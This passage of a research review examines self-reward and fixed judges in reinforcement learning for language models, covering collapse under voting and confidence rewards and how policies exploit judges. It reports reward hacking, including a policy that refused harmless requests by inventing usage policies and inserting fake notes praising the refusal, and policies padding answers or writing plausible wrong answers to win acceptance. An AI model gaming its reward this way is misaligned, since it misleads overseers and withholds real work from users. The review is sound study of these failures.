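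On a large training set, self-reward helped at first and later did harm. The researchers trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting. Early in training, it did as well as a model trained with the answer key, or better. Then the voting reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. All five rewards followed this pattern, but the policies failed in different ways:

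- Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards word predictions that are far from uniform, got worse gradually.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word lowers the product.
- The two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question. These changes mostly affected how soon the policy collapsed. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

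Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a policy rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote could answer "0" to every mathematics problem. They propose also rewarding an answer when the reasoning steps that lead to it point consistently towards it. In their tests, though, training on votes worked about as well as GRPO training with the answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 63.6% of 500 mathematics problems before training, 67.8% after training on votes, 67.4% after GRPO training with the answer key and 68.2% after training with their method. It is hard to tell from these final scores what longer training would do.

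In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems each, and one real policy came close to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with majority voting on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged towards a single output. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting.

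Voting and confidence rewards can only strengthen what the starting model already tends to do. Rahman and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.2 3B, whose instruction-tuned version didn't improve under a voting reward. The base version did improve under the same reward after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by supervised training on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. When the supervised training used only the final solutions to the same problems, voting brought no such gain.

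He and colleagues found similar differences between models and suggest using them to test how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Models that could train on their own votes for longer before collapsing tended to gain more. The test needs no labels and took less than a fifth of the tokens that training all seven models with the key would have needed.

These results cover rewards that come directly from the policy's probabilities or its most common answer. He et al. explicitly exclude methods like that of Yuan et al., in which the model writes a judgement of each answer. Such a judgement can contain knowledge missing from the policy's first answer, especially when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

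Countdown, the number puzzle that Simonds and colleagues also used, is hard to solve but easy to check. When He and colleagues had Qwen3 models check their own solutions, the checks became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit them. The checks then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned model of the same size succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so this kind of loop depends heavily on how the judge is set up.

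Written self-judgements have also failed where checking is harder. They failed for the Gemma policy that judged its own mathematics, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment the early gains later disappeared. *CREAM* attributes such declines to bias that accumulates over rounds. None of these results shows errors compounding at the rate in the table. To show that, someone would have to measure the same error after every round.

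### How errors spread between questions

The two-answer calculation treats each question separately, so a correct majority answer should only become more likely. The calculation therefore can't explain why a policy would give the same answer to different questions.

The number of training problems affects whether training is stable. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for the same 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the policy collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times and got the same result each time.

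The stable runs repeated their questions far more often. With 32 problems in each batch, training went through the smallest set 600 times and the set of 512 fewer than 38 times. Repetition alone therefore can't explain this collapse, although Wilson and colleagues predicted that voting would fail when a policy trains on the same questions again.

Training on wrong votes for a few problems did not prevent improvement on others. He et al. trained a policy on its own majority votes for 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers to these problems was right, yet the policy had improved on two sets of competition problems. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the policy only locally. A policy trained for 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems moved about half as far from the original model as one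 trained on 512.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of set size. In a simplified model, every question has two possible answers, and its log-odds have two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The part u_i belongs to question i alone. The number v is shared by all questions and could stand for a general preference, such as one for short answers or for a particular number. The strength of the sharing is λ. When three votes decide each reward, the average change in a question's log-odds is

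$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle, \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here p is the probability of the first answer, N is the number of questions, η is the step size, and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all questions. The first term makes the policy more certain of its current answer to that question. It gets smaller as N grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term pushes the policy towards the same answer on every question, and its strength doesn't depend on N.

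If the policy prefers the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half, the pushes cancel and ⟨F⟩ is zero. Chance makes the balance slightly uneven. This imbalance grows as long as the policy is undecided, which here means that its preferred answers have a probability below about 79%. With more questions, the policy takes longer to make up its mind about each one, and the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical number of questions, it becomes large enough to reverse the policy's preferences on half of them:

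$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here, δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial strength of the preferences in log-odds, and F* is the value of F at the 79% limit. Doubling λ should therefore cut the critical number to about a quarter.

Ding ran simulations in which the majority answer was initially right on 80% of questions. With λ at 0.1 and preferred answers starting at a probability of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Below it, the policy became more certain but its accuracy hardly changed. Above it, the average voting reward rose to 0.999, but accuracy fell to 50% because every question ended with the same answer. Self-reward can therefore make the policy wrong on questions where its first votes were right.

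Wilson and colleagues found that voting errors on different problems had almost no direction in common at the start of training. This is compatible with Ding's model, in which the shared part of the errors is also tiny at first. Wilson and colleagues' run lasted only 26 steps, which may have been too short for the shared part to grow.

A test on a small neural network supports the role of the shared part. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. An ordinary network trained on its own votes collapsed more often as the number of questions increased. Ding then changed the design so that any shift common to all inputs cancelled out, and the network never collapsed. Adding a shared shift back made it collapse again.

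The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Simulations based on measurements of the untouched networks were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one confident network, the theory predicted no collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried rewarding a balanced mix of answers. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. None of these tests included a pretrained language model, so the theory remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of what He and colleagues saw.

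### When repeated training does not amplify a trait

Training a model on its own output doesn't always strengthen its habits. If the model learns to copy a sample of its own answers, and no judge favours some over others, the difference between the rewards is zero, so L in the two-answer calculation stays the same on average, apart from sampling error.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that repeating the finetuning mostly changed nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, cynicism about people or a superstitious belief in luck. In each cycle, they collected answers from the newest model and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at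 least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

Most traits stayed about the same or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. With enough data, a trait could last for 20 cycles without getting stronger.

The exceptions were hard to reproduce. A belief in luck grew when the researchers created it with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. They also repeated some of the runs that had shown growth, using different random seeds but the same first model. The belief in luck didn't grow in any of ten repeats, and flattery grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model, they didn't reproduce the growth.

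DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues marked the newest model's answers as better and the original model's answers as worse, without having a judge compare them. The preferred answer in each pair was therefore always in the newest model's style, as might happen if users kept preferring the latest version.

The trait reliably grew over a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the last model, sometimes until it reached an extreme. It mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model, even though the preferred answers still came from the newest model. The one exception was a constant learning rate with a large amount of data per cycle, where the growth stopped after the second cycle.

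This fits the two-answer calculation. Continuing from the last model adds a new push to all the earlier ones, while restarting leaves only the latest push. In these experiments, the DPO penalty also measured distance from the model that began the cycle, so restarting kept both the starting weights and the reference the same in every cycle. Yuan and colleagues' method continues from the last model, so judge errors can grow.

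Amplification often damaged the model's writing, which would make the amplification easier to notice. In one run that used imitation to amplify a belief in luck, the final model wrote little except lucky emojis. DPO did less damage. Sentences became much shorter, but coherence scores stayed fairly high in many runs, so a model could become considerably more biased and still appear to work.

The experiments used small datasets, single-turn conversations and only 12 test questions per trait, and none had a judge that could start penalizing a trait once it became extreme. Since Roe and colleagues measured traits and coherence but not problem-solving, it is unclear how much useful learning a developer would lose by restarting each round from the original model.

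## Whether a fixed judge stays reliable as the policy changes

In the two-answer calculation, a fixed judge favoured the flawed answer by the same amount in every round. A real judge's errors vary more from round to round, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, which the judge may score less accurately.

### Falling behind and exploitation

A fixed judge *falls behind* when the policy's answers become so good that the judge can no longer tell which are better. Its scores bunch together near the top of the scale, as in the earlier example of a judge with five criteria, and the true quality of the answers levels off. The policy *exploits* the judge when it finds a kind of answer that the judge overrates, which leads to reward hacking. Exploitation can undo progress the policy has already made, rather than only preventing further progress.

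Simonds et al. and Chu et al. both blamed plateaus on frozen judges, which seem to have fallen behind the policy. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives a more detailed example from virtual try-on, in which a model generates pictures of a person wearing a chosen garment. A judge checked each picture against written criteria. It marked 14% of the criteria as failed early in training, but only 3% by the 40th iteration, when the reward peaked.

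Ties become much more common at such a low failure rate. Suppose a judge checks eight answers against one criterion, and each answer fails independently. All eight get the same verdict about 30% of the time if the failure rate is 14%, and about 78% of the time if it is 3%. In the other groups, GRPO amplifies the differences between answers. If one answer in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, whether the failure is real or the judge made a mistake. In the try-on experiment, the reward collapsed after its peak, and by the end the judge was marking 19% of the criteria as failed. A judge that falls behind the policy can therefore lead to a decline as well as a plateau.

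In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how policies exploit a fixed reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores for the policies kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes a fixed reward model's loss of accuracy to the change in the policy's answers. The reward model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, and it can usually only approximate human judgement. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. If the starting policy's answers are all 100 to 300 words long, the best line slopes upwards, and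 the reward model will overrate a 600-word answer. More comparisons of the starting policy's answers wouldn't change the slope.

Length was also the judge's weakness in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). The judge was a discriminator, a network that learns to tell experts' answers from the policy's. The researchers compared two matched training runs, one with the discriminator frozen and one with it continually updated. Average answer length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words) with the frozen discriminator, and from 553 to 648 with the updated one. The frozen discriminator eventually ranked the policy's answers above the experts' more than 90% of the time. The policy trained with the updated discriminator won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the other policy. This is strong evidence against freezing the judge, but it doesn't support a shared loop,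 because the updated discriminator kept learning from experts' answers.

### Confidence scored by a fixed model

The sharpest evidence against freezing comes from an experiment where the judge started as the same model as the policy. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which trains a model with GRPO using only its own confidence as the reward. The measure is self-certainty, one of the five rewards that He and colleagues compared:

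$$u(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here q is the question, o is the answer and |o| is its length in tokens. The distribution p gives the model's probabilities for the next token, while U gives every token the same probability. KL measures how much the two differ. On 500 test problems, training on this reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with the answer key.

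Zhao and colleagues then compared using the frozen starting model to score the policy's answers for the reward with using the current policy. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned around step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy was the scorer, and training stayed stable.

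Adding easily predicted tokens can raise the reward because the reward is the average certainty over the whole text. If a 400-token answer has an average certainty of 20, adding 400 such tokens with an average of 26 raises the reward to 23 without improving the solution.

It is less clear why updating the scorer helped. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reward changing along with the policy. This may work because training also makes the current policy more confident in its ordinary answers, so the padding adds less by comparison, but they didn't test that explanation.

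Updating the scorer doesn't always prevent the behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, with the current policy as the scorer, training broke down almost immediately. Before training, the model already tended to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. The researchers fixed this by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem.

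### Why other confidence rewards collapsed

Training length partly explains why Intuitor was stable despite evidence that confidence rewards lead to collapse. The current policy supplied the self-certainty reward in every run below.

| Study | Policy | Training problems | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, main run | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 58 steps, about one pass | Accuracy rose |
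| Zhao and colleagues, longer run | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | Two passes | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 | One pass | Gradual decline after early gains, but no collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 | More than 200 steps | Collapse after about 200 steps |

Step counts aren't directly comparable across Zhao and colleagues' runs, because their main run used 896 answers per step and their comparison of frozen and updated scorers used only 224. In the comparison, the policy therefore learned to exploit the frozen scorer after about 22,400 answers, which is less than half a pass through the training problems if each problem still had seven answers. The comparison shows that a frozen scorer can fail sooner than an updated one, but it provides little evidence about how an updated one performs over a long run.

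The amount of data doesn't explain Intuitor's stability, since Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 problems, far more than the 512 at which He and colleagues saw voting collapse. But Zhao and colleagues' main run had only about a tenth as many steps. In Ding's model of voting, the push towards a single answer builds up over time, so a short run can end before the damage shows. The results from Ding and from He and colleagues are both about voting, though, and self-certainty may behave differently.

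Length of training isn't a complete explanation either, because some confidence rewards fail quickly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers from policies trained on certainty shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while a policy trained with ordinary GRPO still wrote about 5,300. In *Two is better than one* (2026), training on self-certainty alone reduced the policy's answers to templates of about 100 tokens. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three self-rewarding methods collapsed on MATH, the problem set Zhao and colleagues used. One policy trained on majority votes gave "0" as its final answer even after correct reasoning.

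The starting model and the training settings also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then declined at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but trained stably at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

Freezing had the opposite effect in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Before training, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B voted on the answer to each question, and the researchers stored the winning answers as labels. Training on these labels was stable, while training on the current policy's votes tended to collapse. The stored labels produced about the same accuracy as the changing votes.

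One experiment froze a set of labels, and the other froze a scorer. A stored label is a single answer to a single question, so the policy is rewarded only for matching it and gains nothing by padding its response. A frozen scorer rates any text the policy writes, including text the original model would rarely have produced, so the policy has much more room to find something the scorer overrates. But a wrong stored label stays wrong however much the policy improves.

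### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges that reasoned before scoring seemed harder to exploit than judges that scored immediately. Researchers at Meta and Yale trained policies on general requests, which have no answer key. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Each judge stayed fixed while a policy trained on its scores for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored the policies on 1,000 new requests.

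Policies exploited every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented this decline, though with larger judges the reference scores peaked higher and fell later.

A judge's agreement with the reference before training poorly predicted the outcome. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

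| Fixed judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, imitated the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
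| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Eventually fell |

The 4B judge that imitated the reference's reasoning agreed with the reference slightly less than the 14B judge that didn't reason, but only the 4B judge led to a lasting rise in the reference score.

That rise, which seemed to favour reasoning judges, didn't mean better answers. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and inserted a false end-of-answer marker followed by a note praising the refusal. In one case, it refused to write a 350-word essay about good habits because of a supposed ban on writing text.

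The reference judge rewarded such answers even after the researchers had repeatedly changed its instructions to warn against them. So did GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on difficult general requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, nearly matching OpenAI's much stronger o3 model. This policy also relied on tricks, such as inventing extra requirements that its own answer met.

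The policy therefore exploited its judge in a way that also misled the evaluators, and the experiment would have looked like a success for reasoning judges if nobody had read the answers. A likely reason the reference judge was misled is that judges trained to imitate its reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so an answer that misled one usually misled the other. Judges that learned to reason without this imitation may have had different weaknesses, so the reference judge could still detect the decline. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the explanation doesn't account for GPT-4.1's mistakes.

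### Which biases the policy finds

Not every bias in a judge leads to exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding known biases to a judge's scores:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times b$$

The clean score came from Qwen3.5-27B, which rated each answer against written criteria. A second copy of the model checked each answer for one chosen feature and set b to 1 if it was present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessings and self-praise. The researchers tested each feature with a Qwen3-4B policy on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice.

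The policy exploited all of the eight biases except blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in answers on those datasets for the policy to find the bonus, and that it might have done so with longer training.

The table shows when exploitation began for the other six. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. The final column gives a test score after training, from IFBench for the VerInstruct policies and HealthBench for the others.

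| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

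On both sets of tasks, exploitation started earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio, probably because training on the clean score already encourages features that are common in good answers, giving the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with trigger phrases. But six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship.

The biases that the policy took longest to exploit did the most harm. Without added bias, training raised the test score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the scores fell to 23.7 and 36.1, but exploitation didn't begin until after step 450. A developer who tested this judge for only 300 steps would have seen no sign of the problem. The other two HealthBench policies also exploited the judge but kept some of their improvement.

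The policy's abilities also limited how quickly exploitation spread. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the required format spread more slowly. When asked to use it, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made the policy discover the biases sooner but barely changed how quickly the format spread afterwards.

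### Weak and strong fixed judges

How long a fixed judge remains useful also depends on how good it is at the start. Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, using networks that outline organs in medical images. For chest X-rays, the policy first learned from two labelled images. It then proposed several outlines for each new image, and a fixed judge ranked them for DPO. The judge was another network. Its weak version was trained on three labelled X-rays and its strong version on six. It scored each proposal by how much it overlapped with the judge's own outline.

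The table shows how closely the policy's outlines matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column covers the final six passes through the training images. Its scores come from a different set of images than the others, so small differences along a row mean little.

| Images | Fixed judge | Before DPO | At its best | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Weak | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
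| Chest X-rays | Strong | 0.558 | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| Heart scans | Weak | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.482 |
| Heart scans | Strong | 0.573 | 0.716 | 0.695 |

The policy improved at first and then declined with the weak judge, but improved more and stayed fairly stable with the strong one. The contrast was less clear on X-rays when the policy had started with six labelled images. In that case its score dropped with both judges, from 0.745 to 0.729 with the weak one and from 0.766 to 0.743 with the strong one.

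This kind of judge gives its highest score to an outline identical to its own, so if the policy's outlines become more accurate than the judge's, training pulls them back towards the judge's mistakes. The researchers used the true outlines to measure how strongly wrongly ranked pairs influenced training. With a weak judge on X-rays, that influence grew steadily.

The judge's errors were only part of the problem. Standard DPO gives more influence to pairs whose outlines differ over a large area, so a single bad ranking can make the policy much worse. When Kalisch and colleagues removed this effect but kept the same weak judges, the policy finished at 0.619 instead of 0.565 on X-rays, and at 0.581 instead of 0.482 on heart scans.

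A late decline in a policy's win rate doesn't always mean that a fixed judge has failed. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with three rounds of DPO. After each round, a fixed reward model, UltraRM-13B, ranked the policy's new answers for the next round. When they randomly reversed 10% of the preference labels, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Without the reversals, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%.

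The average score UltraRM gave also fell in the third round of the run with reversed labels, from 0.621 to 0.589. If the policy had been exploiting the judge, this score should have risen. Fu and Xue blame the drop on errors that accumulated because each round's policy became the reference model for the next.

A fixed judge can also stay reliable throughout a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and compared its estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote over 100 steps. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. Answers grew longer, but the added length did not raise their reward.

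The researchers had calibrated this judge by adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right. Calibration probably isn't why the policy didn't exploit the judge, because an uncalibrated judge built on the same model didn't overrate the policy either, and its average reward was 9 to 13 points too low. A more likely reason is that the judge was much larger than the policy. The run was also less than a tenth as long as the longest ones in the study of reasoning judges, but Zhao and colleagues' policy had learned to exploit its frozen scorer, which measured confidence rather than correctness, after a similar number of answers.

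## Whether a different model is different enough

The case for a separate judge rests on the assumption that a model with different weights makes different mistakes. Proponents of a third position argue that a judge protects training by forming its judgement independently of the answer under review, and that different weights alone don't ensure this independence. Two models from different developers may both accept a wrong answer because it looks right, while a single model may reject it if it first works out its own answer.

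Chenyu Zhou develops this position in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The earlier example of reward hacking, a Gemma policy, comes from this paper, but the main experiments used Qwen3 models.

### Wrong answers that look right

Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, which held its accuracy at 20.9%. Zhou kept accuracy low deliberately, so that the judge would see many wrong answers it might accept. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model accepted or rejected them without an answer key, and Zhou used DPO to train the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

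On the 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy ended at 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

A short formula shows where the extra acceptance came from. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

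$$P = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

The first term covers right answers and the second covers wrong ones. With the starting figures,

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

So before any training, 72% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong. In one of the three runs, f then rose from 65.1% to 90.6% while t stayed at about 96%, which means that nearly all the additional answers the judge accepted were wrong.

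Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$P - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. At an accuracy of 20.9%, the gap can be at most 79 points, and the measured gap reached 73.5.

The ceiling explains why the problem was milder for accurate policies. Policies that could reason step by step started with 76% to 88% of answers right, and their gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. But a small gap doesn't mean the judge is reliable, because the gap can also be small when there are few wrong answers to accept. In one step-by-step run that began at 84% accuracy, the judge ended up accepting 54% of wrong answers.

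Freezing the judge would not have solved the problem. Chenyu Zhou had the original, untrained judge rate the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Since the judge was the same, the increase came from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

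A control run with an answer key rules out DPO as the cause. With the same data and algorithm, rewarding answers that matched the key raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap by less than 1 point. Rewarding answers that the judge accepted raised the judge's acceptance rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

Two of the five Gemma runs did not go wrong, however. In these, the judge's acceptance rate fell slightly instead of rising, from about 65% to 60% in one and 64% in the other. In the other three runs, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The five runs differed only in their random seeds, so one run without these problems is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

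### The same answers, scored by other models

Chenyu Zhou then gave the Qwen policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. The table covers only the run with the least inflation. The margin is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that accepts answers at random has a margin of zero.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Margin, before → after |
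|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

After training, every judge was worse at telling this policy's right answers from its wrong ones, although the policy had never seen a verdict from most of them. Gemma, from another family, was more lenient than the policy's own model both before and after training. Llama declined least, but the figures imply that it also accepted fewer right answers after training (65%, down from 75%), which accounts for about half of the fall in its margin.

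Requiring all three families to agree helped little, mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. After training, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 92% and 57% of wrong answers. If their errors had been unrelated, they would still have unanimously accepted 47%. The actual figure was 55%, so shared mistakes explain only part of the result. Shared mistakes mattered more in a test on computer programs, where three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that unrelated errors would produce.

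The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, no ordinary voting rule can avoid the problem. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility. Then making a wrong answer look more plausible can only raise its chance of passing, whether the rule requires one vote, a majority or all of them. The proof depends on the judges sharing these signs, so it doesn't cover a judge that rejects an answer using information the others lack. The five-judge vote in Yue and Vance's experiment failed in the opposite direction, with judges from several model families rejecting the same right answers.

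### How much a judge from another family helped

Scoring finished answers is an easier test of a new judge than training with it, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to that judge. Chenyu Zhou therefore trained the Qwen policy with Llama as the judge. On 128 test questions, Llama's acceptance rate ended 40 percentage points above the policy's accuracy, compared with a gap of 61 points on the same questions when the policy judged itself.

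Much of that difference was probably there before training. Llama started as the stricter judge, rejecting more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and rejecting right answers also narrows the gap. If the two judges' rates on the full test set also hold for these 128 questions, where accuracy began at 30.5%, the formula gives a starting gap of about 26 points for Llama and 44 for Qwen. Training would then have widened the gap by about 14 points with Llama and 17 with Qwen. Results with Llama varied by around 9 points between runs, so the smaller increase with Llama is not evidence that it was harder for the policy to exploit.

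A judge's strictness also depends on whose answers it is judging. When Llama 3.1 8B was both policy and judge, it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 48% of Qwen's. Instructions can matter even more than the choice of model. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest for each problem. With a strict prompt, Llama's acceptance rate for the chosen programs was 11 percentage points below the share that passed the unit tests, while with a lenient prompt it was 72 points above.

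Using the three-family panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the training, accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before it and 85% after. Satisfying three judges at once required the policy to learn what judges in general accept.

### A judge that answers first

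Telling the judge to be careful didn't fix the problem. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. Chenyu Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. Although the policy's answer was still in the prompt, false positives fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. The same change raised a Llama judge's margin from 0.08 to 0.91.

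Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. The clearest comparison is for the Gemma policy, where a Qwen3-4B judge rated wrong answers under both procedures. In the two inflated runs tested this way, the judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it saw them from the start, and 1% or less when it had to solve the problem first.

The procedure also remained reliable when used as a training reward. Across three runs with the Qwen policy, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

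A simple bound explains the low false-positive rate. Let s be the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1 - s$$

The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems, which puts the limit on its false-positive rate at 7%. The limit can also help identify a judge that only appears to work independently. The careful-judge prompt told the model to solve the problem first, but its false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

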